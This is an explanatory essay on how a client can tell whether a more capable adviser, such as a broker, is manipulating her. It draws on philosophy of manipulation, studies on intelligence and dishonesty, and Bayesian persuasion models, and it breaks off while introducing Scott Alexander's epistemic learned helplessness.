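# Whether a Cleverer Adviser Is Manipulating You, and How to Tell from Outside

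## What manipulation by a cleverer adviser is

Manipulation is influence over another person by means other than force or honest reasoning. Philosophers have published papers on what the word means since the 1970s, and lawyers and political theorists have since joined them, but they have not agreed on a definition. The subject gets harder when the influencer reasons better or knows more than the person being influenced. Imagine a retired engineer who keeps most of her savings in her old employer's shares. Her broker calls on a Tuesday and tells her to sell by Friday. He says that the firm's largest contract is up for renewal, two rivals have cut their prices, and the share price does not yet reflect this. She goes through the argument, looks up what she can, and finds nothing wrong with it. But she does not know whether the broker is trying to spare her a loss or wants the fee on whatever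 she buys next.

In this example the broker is the adviser and the engineer is the client, who has to decide and cannot fully check what he tells her. A doctor, a lawyer or an AI system could take his place. She needs to know whether he understands the market well enough for his advice to be worth having, and what he is aiming at. These are easy to confuse, because "I trust my broker" can refer to either. Her failure to find a mistake is some evidence of his ability, since he can at least build an argument that she cannot fault. But it is very little evidence about his aim, since a broker who was after the fee would also have brought such an argument. His aim matters more as the capability gap between them widens, because if she could check the advice herself, she would hardly need to care why he gave it.

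### Persuasion, coercion and deception

*Manipulation* (Todd, 2013) describes two men who try to get Valerie's money without manipulating her. Cody threatens to kill her unless she hands it over, which is coercion. Rick, who works for a charity, points out the moral reasons he thinks she has to help people in need. This is rational persuasion, which means influencing someone by offering reasons and evidence that the speaker considers good.

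Deception means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, and it does not require a false statement. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, the first chapter of a book on manipulation, has a caller who wants to know whether Nicky is at home. The answer comes back that Nicky is not home on Wednesdays. This is true, but today is not Wednesday, and the speaker knows that the caller thinks it is. (An adviser can do something similar with true evidence that he has picked to suit his conclusion.)

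Not everyone agrees that deception is always manipulation. Todd borrows a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, in which a man at a fork in the road sends travellers bound for Pinsk to Minsk instead, and adds that the man might get a dollar for every car that arrives there. Todd doubts that the man manipulates the travellers, even though he deceives them for profit, because he uses no special knowledge of their situation or psychology and relies only on the general habit of believing directions. Others count deception as a kind of manipulation.

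### Four accounts, and a case against each

Most theories of manipulation are attempts to describe what manipulators do, because defining manipulation as any influence other than persuasion and coercion would include far too much.

According to the account that Gorin (2014) treats as dominant in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, manipulators bypass or subvert the other person's reason. This account handles many cases well. In one of Gorin's examples, a doctor believes that a scarce treatment would be wasted on a ninety-year-old patient who insists on having it. Nine in ten patients survive the treatment. He tells her, truthfully, that one in ten dies, and she declines it. His wording changed her mind through a known flaw in how people weigh risks. But much innocent influence also bypasses reason. An applicant who dresses well for a job interview hopes to make an impression that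 no argument supports, and, as Cohen remarks, people call this dressing appropriately. A narrower version of the account counts only hidden influence as manipulation. But *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) points out that nagging and guilt trips happen in plain view, and most people would call them manipulative.

A second family of theories treats manipulation as trickery. In Robert Noggle's version, the manipulator tries to put the target into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that does not fit the situation, or attention fixed on something less important. This makes it easier to explain why interview clothes are not manipulative, and why a lie and a guilt trip seem related. Cohen offers a counterexample in which Daphne wants Gabby to choose option D over option A, though Gabby is indifferent between them. Daphne argues first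 for B, some time later for C, and finally for D, giving relevant arguments at each step. Gabby ends up where Daphne planned, having reasoned properly and lost nothing by her own standards, yet it still looks like manipulation. The case is uncomfortable for anyone with a cleverer adviser, because an adviser who can plan several steps ahead may never need to say anything unsound.

Other writers place manipulation on a scale of pressure between rational persuasion, which exerts none, and coercion, which exerts the most. In Cohen's counterexample, a gang member threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes, while a rich man who likes toying with people offers you a million dollars for them on the spot. The offer may well be harder to resist, yet it is manipulative while the threat is coercive. Plenty of manipulation also involves no pressure at all, such as listing first the option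 you want someone to pick.

Gorin's own proposal is that manipulative influence fails to track reasons. His argument for it begins with a case that the bypassing view cannot handle. Jacques believes that life would be pointless without God, and that a pointless life would not be worth continuing. His cousin James stands to inherit from him. James finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them; Jacques reflects, accepts them and kills himself. James has told no lies and exploited no bias, and Jacques's reasoning worked as it should. From this Gorin concludes that a person can manipulate another using nothing except good reasons or sound arguments. The full definition, as Cohen reports it, says that A manipulates B when A deliberately and without coercion gets B to do something and one of these conditions holds:

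1. A thinks that B does not have sufficient reason to do it.
2. A thinks that B does have sufficient reason, but that is not what moves A.
3. B's reason does move A, but A deliberately brings B round by way of a different one.
4. A uses a means of influence that does not reliably follow reasons, such as framing or background music.

On this account, the broker manipulates the engineer if he wants his fee and the merits of the sale play no part in his motives, even when his argument is sound and the sale is right for her. That seems a fair description of some brokers, but the account may also cover much ordinary paid advice. Cohen raises a version of this worry, that if people always have some selfish motive, as many thinkers have believed, almost all good advice would count as manipulation.

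Cohen also gives a contrasting case. Michael thinks that Rachel should stop looking for a job and take a master's degree. The advice is excellent, and he gives it for that reason. He plans to do the same himself, but he knows that Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he hides his enthusiasm with a straight face and a flat voice. Cohen thinks that Michael is acting manipulatively, although he has no ulterior motive and offers a real reason. A defender of Gorin could reply that the flat voice influences Rachel in a way that does not follow reasons. The reply works, but it implies that a friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder is manipulative too, because the pat does not follow reasons either.

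### Where the dispute stands

Cohen (2025) concludes that no definition of manipulation will work. *Manipulation*, a later chapter of the same book, treats it as a cluster concept, meaning one with a set of criteria, none of which is necessary. On his theory, a metaphor he calls mechanification unites the cases. To see an act as manipulation is to see it as operating a person like a machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (March 2026 version), the features that make the metaphor fit include getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological weaknesses, a lack of transparency, unwanted effects on the target, and departure from what people would expect in the situation. An act can have more or fewer of these features, and to a greater or lesser degree, so there is no sharp line where manipulation begins.

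Noggle's 2025 Mistake Account tries to define manipulation in a way that covers both trickery and pressure. It says that each works through a mistake, because the tricked person adopts a faulty state of mind and the pressured person acts against their own better judgement. Cohen objects with the example of a parent who does not want to go camping. The other parent calls out to ask the children who wants to go, and they cheer. Giving in is now sensible, so the reluctant parent seems to make no mistake. The other parent has changed their situation without interfering with their reasoning, a distinction that Noggle himself draws in *Manipulation in Politics* (2021).

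Cohen seems to be right about definitions so far, since each proposed definition misclassifies some case. A client doesn't need to know whether "manipulation" is the right word for what her broker is doing, but she does need to know whether he would still have told her to sell if he had thought the sale was bad for her. Gorin's definition already uses a similar question to distinguish an adviser who would give the advice only if it served the client from one who merely happens to find that it does.

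### Aims and results

Manipulation need not hurt anyone. The framing effect that steered the ninety-year-old away from her treatment can also help a severely depressed patient make the choice she would endorse on reflection. Gorin uses the depressed patient's case to show that a manipulator may even help the person being manipulated to reason. Most philosophers still find something objectionable in well-meant manipulation, but Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad.

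Harmful advice need not be manipulative. The man at the fork harms travellers with a plain falsehood. A broker who sincerely but wrongly predicts a crash harms his client without any deception.

So the adviser's aim and the quality of the advice can vary separately. In the table below, an adviser aims for the client if he would withdraw the advice once he thought it was bad for her. He aims against her if he would give it anyway, even if only out of indifference.

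| | The sale is good for the client | The sale is bad for the client |
|---|---|---|
| **The broker aims for her** | He expects the shares to fall, and they fall. | He expects the shares to fall, and they double. |
| **The broker aims against her** | He wants the fee and would have said "sell" regardless. The shares happen to fall. | He wants the fee and thinks the shares sound. She sells, and they double. |

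An adviser can manipulate a client whether he is serving her interests or his own. A broker who is right about the shares and wants only to protect her might still frighten her with a story about a ruined pensioner because he expects her to dither. The client usually learns in time whether the advice was right, but nobody ever shows her whose interests the broker was serving. A broker who wanted his fee and happened to be right leaves her with the same happy memory as one who was looking after her.

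### What the client can see

Someone judging an adviser from outside cannot see his intentions. The engineer hears what the broker says and sees how he behaves. She may find out how he earns his money, and later she sees how the shares performed. Three of Gorin's four conditions concern the adviser's beliefs or motives, so even a client who accepted the definition could not directly check whether it applied. She has to infer his aim from what she can observe, and two ideas from probability help her avoid mistakes in doing so.

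The base rate is how common something is in the relevant group. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 10 of every 100 brokers would push a sale they thought was bad for the client. The engineer should then start with a 10 per cent chance that her broker is one of them, before she considers anything about him in particular.

The likelihood ratio says how far an observation should move her from there. It is the probability of seeing the observation if the suspicion is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the suspicion is false. Her broker set a deadline of Friday. Say that 60 per cent of the self-serving brokers set short deadlines and 20 per cent of the others do, because markets sometimes really do move fast. The ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3. Out of 100 brokers, then, 6 of the 10 self-serving ones set a deadline, and so do 18 of the other 90. That makes 24 brokers with deadlines,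 of whom 6 are self-serving, and her estimate rises from 10 per cent to 25. The general rule, known as Bayes' rule, is easiest to state in odds:

*odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio*

Here the deadline raises the odds that the broker is working against her from 1:9 to 3:9. It is a warning sign, but the broker is still three times as likely to be on her side as not. With a base rate of 1 in 100, the same deadline would raise her estimate only to about 3 per cent.

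What impressed her most was that she could not fault his argument. If the broker reasons much better than she does, he can produce such an argument whether or not the sale is good for her. If 90 per cent of brokers of each kind can do this, the ratio is 1 and her estimate stays at 10 per cent. His skill could still count against him if clever people were more inclined than others to exploit those who trust them, but in that case she would have started from the wrong base rate.

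## Whether cleverer people are more likely to exploit others

If clever brokers exploit their clients more often than other brokers do, the engineer's starting figure of 10 per cent was too low for her broker. The suspicion that they do combines three claims: that clever people are better at manipulating others, more willing to do it, and more often in a position to do it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because someone can be good at manipulation without wanting to manipulate anyone, or want to without having the chance.

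### Ability

Most people are poor at spotting lies. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* (Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of 247 samples, in which people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Even a clumsy liar therefore often succeeds, which leaves less room for intelligence to make a difference.

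To test whether cognitive ability helps people lie believably, Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues recruited 400 Polish adults and asked for their views on divisive public issues. Each participant argued for their real position and for its opposite, aloud on one topic and in writing on another, and tried to sound sincere throughout. Three raters read each text or transcript and judged whether the person meant it. The participants also took tests of working memory, task switching, verbal fluency and fluid intelligence, which is the capacity to reason through unfamiliar problems. Only fluid intelligence was associated with believable lying, and only in the spoken statements, which participants had to make without preparation. The researchers also cite an earlier study of 55 people that found no link between intelligence and lying ability.

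The difference between speech and writing matters for advice because a broker usually prepares his pitch. If preparation removes the advantage of being cleverer, a client can't assume that a persuasive pitch took much intelligence. But nobody in this experiment had to build a false case that would survive a client's questions, which is much harder than faking an opinion for two minutes.

Bullshit comes closer to what a self-serving adviser does. Psychologists use the word for talk that aims to convince or impress without concern for whether it is true. A broker who would say "sell" whatever he thought of the shares fits the description. In two studies with 1,017 participants, Martin Harry Turpin and colleagues found that people who produced more satisfying bullshit tended to be more intelligent, and that observers also judged them more intelligent (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Bullshit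 Ability as an Honest Signal of Intelligence*, 2021). But Dolan's *New psychology research indicates that bullshitting is sign of intelligence* (2021) points out that the skilled bullshitters did not necessarily bullshit often.

There is some support for the claim that cleverer people are better at exploiting others, at least when they have to improvise. This is unsurprising, since reasoning well helps with most tasks that involve planning and language.

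### The evil genius hypothesis

Research on willingness to exploit others mostly concerns three personality traits that psychologists call the dark triad. Machiavellianism is a cold, calculating readiness to manipulate people, narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, and psychopathy combines callousness and lack of remorse with impulsive, often antisocial behaviour. Researchers usually measure the traits with questionnaires, in which people high in Machiavellianism agree with statements such as "It's wise to keep track of information that you can use against people later."

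The "evil genius" hypothesis holds that gifted people are more likely to exploit others, perhaps because their intelligence lets them escape some of the usual consequences of treating people badly. It predicts a positive correlation between intelligence and the dark traits. The "compensatory" hypothesis predicts a negative correlation, because it holds that people turn to manipulation when they lack the ability to get ahead in more respectable ways.

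*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) pooled 48 samples with 10,313 people, leaving out prisoners and psychiatric patients. The average correlations between intelligence and the three traits, narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, ran from −0.05 to 0.03, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.05 accounts for 0.25% of the variation between people. These results count against a general link in either direction, although a positive link in some groups and a negative one in others could still cancel out. The review found a hint of this for Machiavellianism, whose correlation with intelligence was 0.08 among students and −0.04 among everyone else.

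Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, reached much the same conclusion from 143 studies. That total overstates the evidence about manipulation, because the great majority of the studies measured psychopathy. Only 15 results, from 1,901 people, covered Machiavellianism, and their average correlation with intelligence was 0.02 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.02 to 0.07). Psychopathy had a very small negative correlation with intelligence, about −0.08. Its impulsive, lawbreaking part accounted for this; superficial charm and the tendency to manipulate had no relation to intelligence.

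Suppose that the self-serving brokers are the tenth of all brokers with the most Machiavellian personalities, that intelligence and Machiavellianism both follow a bell curve, and that the engineer's broker is cleverer than about 98 per cent of people. These assumptions are invented for illustration. With Michels's average, the chance that he is one of the self-serving tenth rises from the base rate of 10 per cent to about 11 per cent. The ends of the confidence interval give about 9 and 13 per cent. With the invented figures used earlier, a short deadline raised the chance from 10 to 25 per cent.

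One study did find a link between Machiavellianism and intelligence. Christopher Kowalski and colleagues suspected that earlier research had missed it by mostly testing crystallised intelligence, meaning learned knowledge, when manipulating people would take fluid intelligence. Dolan (2018) reports in *Evil geniuses?* that they tested 128 Polish high-school students and found that the more Machiavellian ones tended to have higher fluid intelligence. Kowalski urged caution, partly because the students had above-average IQs. Michels's results also count against the idea that fluid intelligence is what matters. If it were, nonverbal tests, many of which consist of abstract puzzles, should show a stronger link than verbal ones, but Michels found no meaningful difference between them. The finding may have more to do with the students' age, since O'Boyle and colleagues found stronger relations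 between Machiavellianism and intelligence in younger samples. It may therefore not apply to adult advisers.

A more recent study of 701 people did not support the link either. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Is IQ related to "dark triad" traits, like machiavellianism, narcissism, and sadism?*, found a correlation of −0.02 between IQ and Machiavellianism. People with higher IQs tended to score lower on narcissism (−0.20) and on sadism (−0.24), which the study measured instead of psychopathy.

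People with more emotional intelligence, the ability to read and manage feelings, tend to be less Machiavellian, even though knowing what frightens someone could make it easier to manipulate them. In *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits*, Miao, Humphrey and colleagues (2018) found a correlation of −0.29 between emotional intelligence and Machiavellianism across 13 samples and 4,748 people. The correlation was slightly stronger, −0.31, on tests with right and wrong answers, so it does not just come from pleasant people rating themselves as perceptive. Miao and colleagues think empathy explains it, because people who are good at sensing distress tend to care about it. On the same assumptions as before, a broker far above average in emotional intelligence would have about a 3 per cent chance of being in the self-serving tenth. The correlation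 varies by questionnaire, from −0.19 with one emotional intelligence scale to −0.37 with another.

### Lying about a die

Ruffle and Tobol (2016), in *Clever Enough to Tell the Truth*, studied dishonest behaviour instead of relying on what people say about themselves in questionnaires. They had 427 Israeli soldiers each roll a die in private and report the result. Each point reported let a soldier leave the base half an hour earlier on Thursday. The researchers couldn't tell whether any individual soldier had lied, but honest reports from a large group should average about 3.5, with each number coming up about a sixth of the time. If a group's average is well above that, some of its members have lied.

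The soldiers' reported die rolls averaged 3.87, above the 3.5 expected from a fair die. Ruffle and Tobol then compared the reports with the soldiers' scores on the army's entrance assessment, where 52 is the minimum for officer training. Soldiers who scored below 52 reported an average of 4.21, while those who scored 52 or above reported an average of 3.5.

The high scorers reported slightly fewer sixes than chance predicts, 12 per cent rather than about 17. Ruffle and Tobol suggest that soldiers in general may have avoided reporting sixes because leaving three hours early would look suspicious to the others. If so, the high scorers' reports reflected concern for appearances as well as honesty. Still, the high scorers as a group gained no time off by lying.

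A bigger difficulty is that the entrance score combines intelligence with a soldier's school record and, for men, an interview that partly assesses honesty, so the army may simply have identified its honest recruits. Ruffle and Tobol therefore repeated the experiment in a Jerusalem shopping mall with 156 civilians who had finished their military service. Participants earned 10 shekels, a little under three dollars, for each point they reported. They also took two short reasoning tests, one made up of Raven's matrices (puzzles about completing a pattern) and the other of three questions that each invite a quick wrong answer.

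On both tests, people with higher scores tended to report lower rolls. Of the 40 people with the lowest Raven scores, 19 claimed a six, when honest reporting would have produced about 7. Of the 88 people who got at least 11 of the 12 puzzles right, only 10 claimed a six, when about 15 would be expected. Neither income nor the participants' own descriptions of their honesty explained the pattern, and those descriptions did not predict what they reported at all.

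Ruffle and Tobol's explanation is that anyone can see what they would gain by lying about the die, while the bad consequences are uncertain and come later. A liar might get caught, or might feel bad knowing that he cheats for small sums. People who reason better are more likely to think of these consequences before they answer. They may also be quicker to realise that the experiment is a test of honesty.

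One theory predicts the opposite. According to Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues, Information Manipulation Theory 2 treats everyday lies as convenient solutions to awkward situations, which people choose partly by how much mental effort they take. Clever people should then lie more readily, because lying takes them less effort. The experimental results are also mixed. Ruffle and Tobol cite Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May's work of the 1920s with over 10,000 children, which estimated a strong negative correlation (−0.50 to −0.60) between intelligence and deception. But they also cite an experiment by Toke Fosgaard and colleagues (2013) in which people who did better on the trick questions were more likely to cheat.

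Both results could be right if the link between cleverness and cheating depends on how visible the gain is. Ruffle and Tobol say their finding might reverse where everyone can see the drawbacks of cheating but the gains are hidden, since clever people would be the ones to find them. Many of an adviser's opportunities seem to be like this. Every broker knows he could lose his licence for fraud, but it takes some ingenuity to find a sale that pays him well, harms the client and looks like sound advice. The die-roll result should therefore reassure the engineer less than it first appears to.

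### What the studies could have missed

A skilled manipulator can lie on a personality questionnaire to make a better impression. Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues cite research in which more intelligent people were better at faking their answers to suit an employer. If clever Machiavellians also hide their Machiavellianism from psychologists, studies could find no correlation between intelligence and Machiavellianism even if there is a positive one. It isn't clear why they would do this in a study with no job at stake, though some may do it out of habit. O'Boyle and colleagues recommend asking people's acquaintances to rate them instead.

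The psychopathy research partly avoids this problem, because most of the studies in Michels's analysis used a checklist that a trained assessor fills in. But researchers mainly use that checklist on offenders who have been caught, and someone who exploited clients for years unnoticed would not be among them. The die-roll experiment avoids both problems because it did not depend on participants describing themselves honestly or having a criminal record.

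The weakness of Ruffle and Tobol's study is that the prizes were small. The typical soldier valued three hours' early release at 100 shekels, or about 29 dollars, and the civilians could gain at most 50 shekels by reporting a one as a six. A person might well refuse to cheat for that and still be tempted by a commission on someone's life savings. Ruffle and Tobol leave open whether their result would hold at high stakes.

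The results behind these averages also vary widely between studies, and most of that variation remains unexplained. When Michels pooled the individual records from seven psychopathy studies, with 966 people, the correlation with intelligence was −0.32, about four times the size of the main estimate. Michels gives more weight to the main analysis, but warns that the overall figures may not hold in groups that nobody has studied, which could include advisers. O'Boyle and colleagues suspect that dark traits and intelligence may be strongly related in jobs where success depends on handling people, which include much of broking, but they had no data to test this.

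The evidence makes a strong link between cleverness and exploiting others unlikely in the general population, because the questionnaires, the assessors' checklists and the die rolls have different weaknesses and none of them shows clever people to be much worse than others. It does not rule out a link among advisers.

### Opportunity and damage

The claim about opportunity has the least research behind it, though it may be the most plausible of the three. Ruffle and Tobol argue that people of high ability tend to have more successful careers, which give them access to money and power and so more frequent and larger temptations to cheat. They did not measure this. If they are right, clever people could commit more than their share of serious exploitation because they have more opportunities, even if they are no more willing to exploit others than anyone else is.

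Any adviser has the opportunity to mislead his client, so part of this no longer matters once she has one. How much he could get away with still depends on the gap in capability between them, and advisers do distort their advice more where their information advantage is larger. Whatever a broker's intelligence implies about his character, it matters here because it prevents his client from noticing some of what he does.

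Researchers can't use any of these correlations to estimate how often AI advisers exploit people. They can measure how persuasive an AI system is, but they can't infer its aims from a pattern among soldiers and students.

For human advisers, the engineer should keep her estimate of the chance that her broker has bad aims close to 10 per cent, however clever he seems. She still has more reason to worry about a clever broker, because he could cost her more if he is self-serving. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a dull self-serving broker would cost her 2,000 dollars before she caught him, and a brilliant one 20,000. At the same 10 per cent chance of bad aims, her expected loss is 200 dollars with the dull broker and 2,000 with the brilliant one, so it would be worth spending up to ten times as much to find out what the brilliant one is after. Choosing the dull broker would limit her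 losses, but she would give up better advice if the brilliant one is honest.

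## Weighing an argument that the adviser has chosen

The easiest thing for the engineer to examine is the argument she already has. She can look up whether the contract is due for renewal and whether the rivals have cut their prices. If both claims are true, the broker has not lied to her, but he still chose which facts to look into and which to bring her. Economists have worked out how far someone in his position can steer a listener who hears only true reports and reasons about them correctly.

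### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she minds both errors equally. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation, choosing whom to subpoena, what forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness. He must by law report the full result, and the judge knows which investigation he chose.

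Without an investigation the judge acquits everyone, because any given defendant is more likely to be innocent than guilty. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict the guilty 30 per cent and nobody else. The prosecutor does best with something in between, a test that always flags the guilty and also flags three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
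|---|---|---|---|
| **Guilty** | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| **Innocent** | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

If the test clears a defendant, the judge knows that he is innocent. If the test flags him, the chance that he is guilty is 30 in 60, or 50 per cent. She is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she does what the prosecutor wants. The prosecutor could make sure of this by flagging very slightly fewer innocent people. So she convicts 60 defendants out of 100, although she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor picked the test to get convictions.

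He can't do better than 60. Bayes' rule requires the judge's beliefs after the test to average out to her belief before it, and here they do:

*0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3*

She convicts only when she thinks guilt is at least 50 per cent likely. If she convicts a share *x* of defendants, those cases alone contribute at least 0.5*x* to the average, so 0.5*x* cannot exceed 0.3 and *x* cannot exceed 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a persuader cannot do better with any other form of communication when the listener reasons this way.

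The prosecutor benefits because the judge can only convict or acquit. When the test clears a defendant, the judge's estimate of his guilt drops from 30 per cent to zero, but the prosecutor is no worse off because the judge was going to acquit anyway. Similarly, if the engineer means to keep her shares unless someone changes her mind, a broker who wants her to sell is no worse off when a piece of research turns out to be reassuring.

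The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. Without a prosecutor, she would have acquitted everyone and also been right in 70 cases. The prosecutor's evidence changes her verdict for 60 defendants but leaves her just as accurate overall. Her mistakes are now convicting 30 innocent people instead of acquitting 30 guilty ones.

A judge who thought the second mistake much worse would demand stronger evidence. Suppose the prosecutor knows that she will convict only if guilt is at least 90 per cent likely. His best test can then flag only about 3 of the 70 innocent defendants along with the 30 guilty ones, and she reaches the right verdict in about 97 of the 100 cases. Her higher standard gets her better evidence, as long as the prosecutor knows it before he chooses the test.

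### What the judge would have to get wrong

Now suppose the prosecutor uses a test that flags everyone, but the judge believes it flags only the guilty. The prosecutor truthfully reports that the test flagged each of the 100 defendants, so the judge convicts them all and is right 30 per cent of the time. A judge who knew how the test worked would ignore the same reports, acquit everyone and be right 70 per cent of the time.

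A listener who knows how an adviser selects his evidence can always ignore it, so if she makes the best use of it, she cannot do worse on average than if she had never heard it. She can still be unlucky in a single case, as when the engineer sells on good evidence and the shares double. The judge had the right base rate and reasoned correctly from what she believed. The worthless test could leave her worse off only because she was mistaken about how the prosecutor had chosen the evidence.

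Some of the other mistakes real clients make are harmless by this standard. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) studies a listener who gives new evidence too little weight, so her belief moves only part of the way to where Bayes' rule would take it. She misses some good advice, but her caution can't make her worse off than if she had ignored the evidence. If moving part of the way is enough to change her decision, moving the whole way would have changed it too. Overreacting to evidence, however, can leave a listener worse off than ignoring it.

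A client can also be hurt by misjudging the adviser's interests. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) analyses persuasion in settings such as corporate consulting, where the two sides want the same thing in some situations and different things in others. In its model, a client who overestimates how often their interests coincide is easier to persuade and ends up worse off, while one who underestimates it, and so is somewhat too suspicious, gains at the adviser's expense.

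The engineer is most likely to misjudge how much material the broker went through before he found what he showed her. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts' reports on a share are right 70 per cent of the time, that their errors are independent, and that she starts with a 20 per cent chance that selling is right. If the broker commissioned only one report and it recommends selling, the likelihood ratio is 0.7 divided by 0.3, or about 2.3, and her estimate rises to 37 per cent. But perhaps he read five reports and would have shown her any one that recommended selling. He would then have had a report to show her 99.8 per cent of the time if selling were right, and 83 per cent of the time if it were wrong. The ratio falls to 1.2, and the same report raises her estimate only to 23 per cent. She should ask how many he read, since his failure to mention the others could also be evidence.

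### Explaining facts that both can see

An adviser can also mislead a client who has all the facts by offering a false explanation of them. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) analyses persuaders who propose interpretations of past data to listeners who prefer whichever explains the data better.

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested this with an experiment about financial advice. Participants saw ten years of a fictional company's successes and failures. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once in that time, and that its chance of success in any year depended on who was in charge. Participants acting as investors had to estimate the chance of success under the current executive. Before estimating, each received an account from an adviser that gave the year of the change and the chance of success before and after it. The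 researchers paid some advisers for making investors optimistic, some for making them pessimistic and some for making them accurate. Investors did not know which kind of adviser they had.

In one illustration, the change happened in year 6, and the chance of success fell from 66 to 50 per cent. An adviser who wants the investor to be optimistic might move the change to year 3 and claim that the chance rose from 33 to 72 per cent. The earlier date puts more of the good years under the current executive, so the false story still fits the record well.

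Investors who heard such stories from self-interested advisers ended up further from the truth than investors whose advisers were paid for accuracy, even when they knew that the adviser had no information beyond their own. Stories that fitted the data better were more persuasive. When investors had to choose between the true account and one that a human adviser had made up, they chose the made-up one 49 per cent of the time. None of the three protections the researchers tried, including full disclosure of the adviser's incentives, brought the average investor closer to the truth.

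These investors seem to have made the same kind of mistake as the judge with the worthless test. A good fit usually counts in favour of an explanation, because a false one would probably have failed to match the facts somewhere. That reasoning fails when someone has seen the facts first and built the explanation to fit them. Such an adviser still faces a limit. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that the better an interpretation fits the data, the less it moves the listener's beliefs, so an adviser who wants to move them a long way has to accept a worse fit.

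A client can protect herself by asking for more than a story that fits the data. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) compares a naive listener, who accepts any causal story consistent with the data, with a sophisticated one, who accepts it only if the data rule out the alternatives. The broker's story is that rivals have cut their prices and will therefore take the contract. But the rivals may have cut their prices because they were already losing customers to the engineer's old firm, in which case the cuts are a reason to keep the shares. Until she finds a fact that would be true under only one of these stories, the price cuts should hardly change her mind.

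### Withholding a fact for the client's own good

So far the adviser has wanted something other than the truth, but an honest adviser may also leave out evidence because he thinks it would confuse his client. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, gives the example of Anna, who holds a strong pro-choice view and is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob doubt her view. She thinks he would be wrong to doubt it for that reason, so she keeps the facts to herself.

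Breakey calls this rational manipulation. Put in terms of an adviser and a client, it has five conditions:

1. The adviser is trying to persuade the client of a claim.
2. He believes that the claim is true and that the evidence justifies it.
3. He knows of a true fact that she might take as important evidence against the claim.
4. He deliberately leaves it out because he worries that it would mislead her.
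5. She has no compelling reason to expect him to leave out such things.

The fourth condition covers an adviser who buries the fact in small print so that she will miss it, but not one who runs out of time or gives most of his attention to the points he considers strongest. The fifth condition excludes people whose one-sidedness is well known. Jurors know that the rules keep some evidence from them, and customers don't expect a salesman to list his product's faults. Some roles are ambiguous, though. A patient may expect her doctor to mention everything she would find relevant, while the doctor thinks his job is to recommend the best treatment. Someone whose best friend sells cars may expect franker advice than other customers get.

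Breakey argues that rational manipulation is usually wrong. Bob has not agreed to let Anna decide what he hears, and he probably wouldn't if asked. Anna also replaces his judgement with her own while letting him think he is making up his own mind, and any choices he bases on the resulting belief are less fully his. She might also be mistaken. People tend to overrate their own rationality, and managing another person's beliefs requires far more confidence than people usually have reason for. Even if she is right, Bob may drop the belief when he comes across the missing facts, and then stop trusting her.

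Breakey considers the reply that advertisers also influence people, with jingles and attractive models, and few people object much. But someone can step back from a jingle and think the purchase over, whereas Anna has interfered with the thinking that Bob would use to step back. It might also seem to be Bob's job to look for the other side of the argument, but he has no reason to if Anna seems to be giving him the whole picture.

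The third reply is that true beliefs matter, and that withholding a fact sometimes produces them. Breakey accepts that this might be enough in a rare, urgent, very high-stakes case, but not in ordinary life. *Informing agents amidst biased narratives* (Jain, 2023) gives the reply some support. It models a well-meaning person who supplies data and a biased narrator who interprets them. The listener adopts whichever interpretation fits best. Full disclosure can backfire in this model, because more precise data can give the narrator more material for his interpretation. Breakey discusses a similar argument about climate science by the philosopher Stephen John. John argues that most people idealise how scientists work, so learning about normal practices can lead them to doubt sound results. He concludes that scientists have reason to keep those practices hidden.

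Jain's result makes it harder to claim that more disclosure always helps. But it doesn't show that the adviser must keep his selection secret, and Breakey objects mainly to the secrecy. A broker could tell the engineer at the start that he will leave out whatever he considers noise, and she could accept this or ask for everything. She would then have reason to expect omissions, so the fifth condition would no longer hold. Many clients would probably agree, since they go to a broker for good results and don't much want to think about shares. Breakey allows for something like this with jurors and drug researchers, who mostly want the right answer and would accept restrictions that help them reach it, but he doesn't offer a verdict for every case.

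If the broker hides inconvenient facts without saying so, she hears a case with nothing against it, and she can't treat the lack of objections as a sign that there are none. This is true whether he hides them for her sake or for his fee.

### When a convincing argument is no evidence

The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that in some fields people should not let arguments change their minds at all. He made this case in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), which he later republished with small edits as Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history, and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals just as obviously correct. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him too, and this continued for several more rounds.

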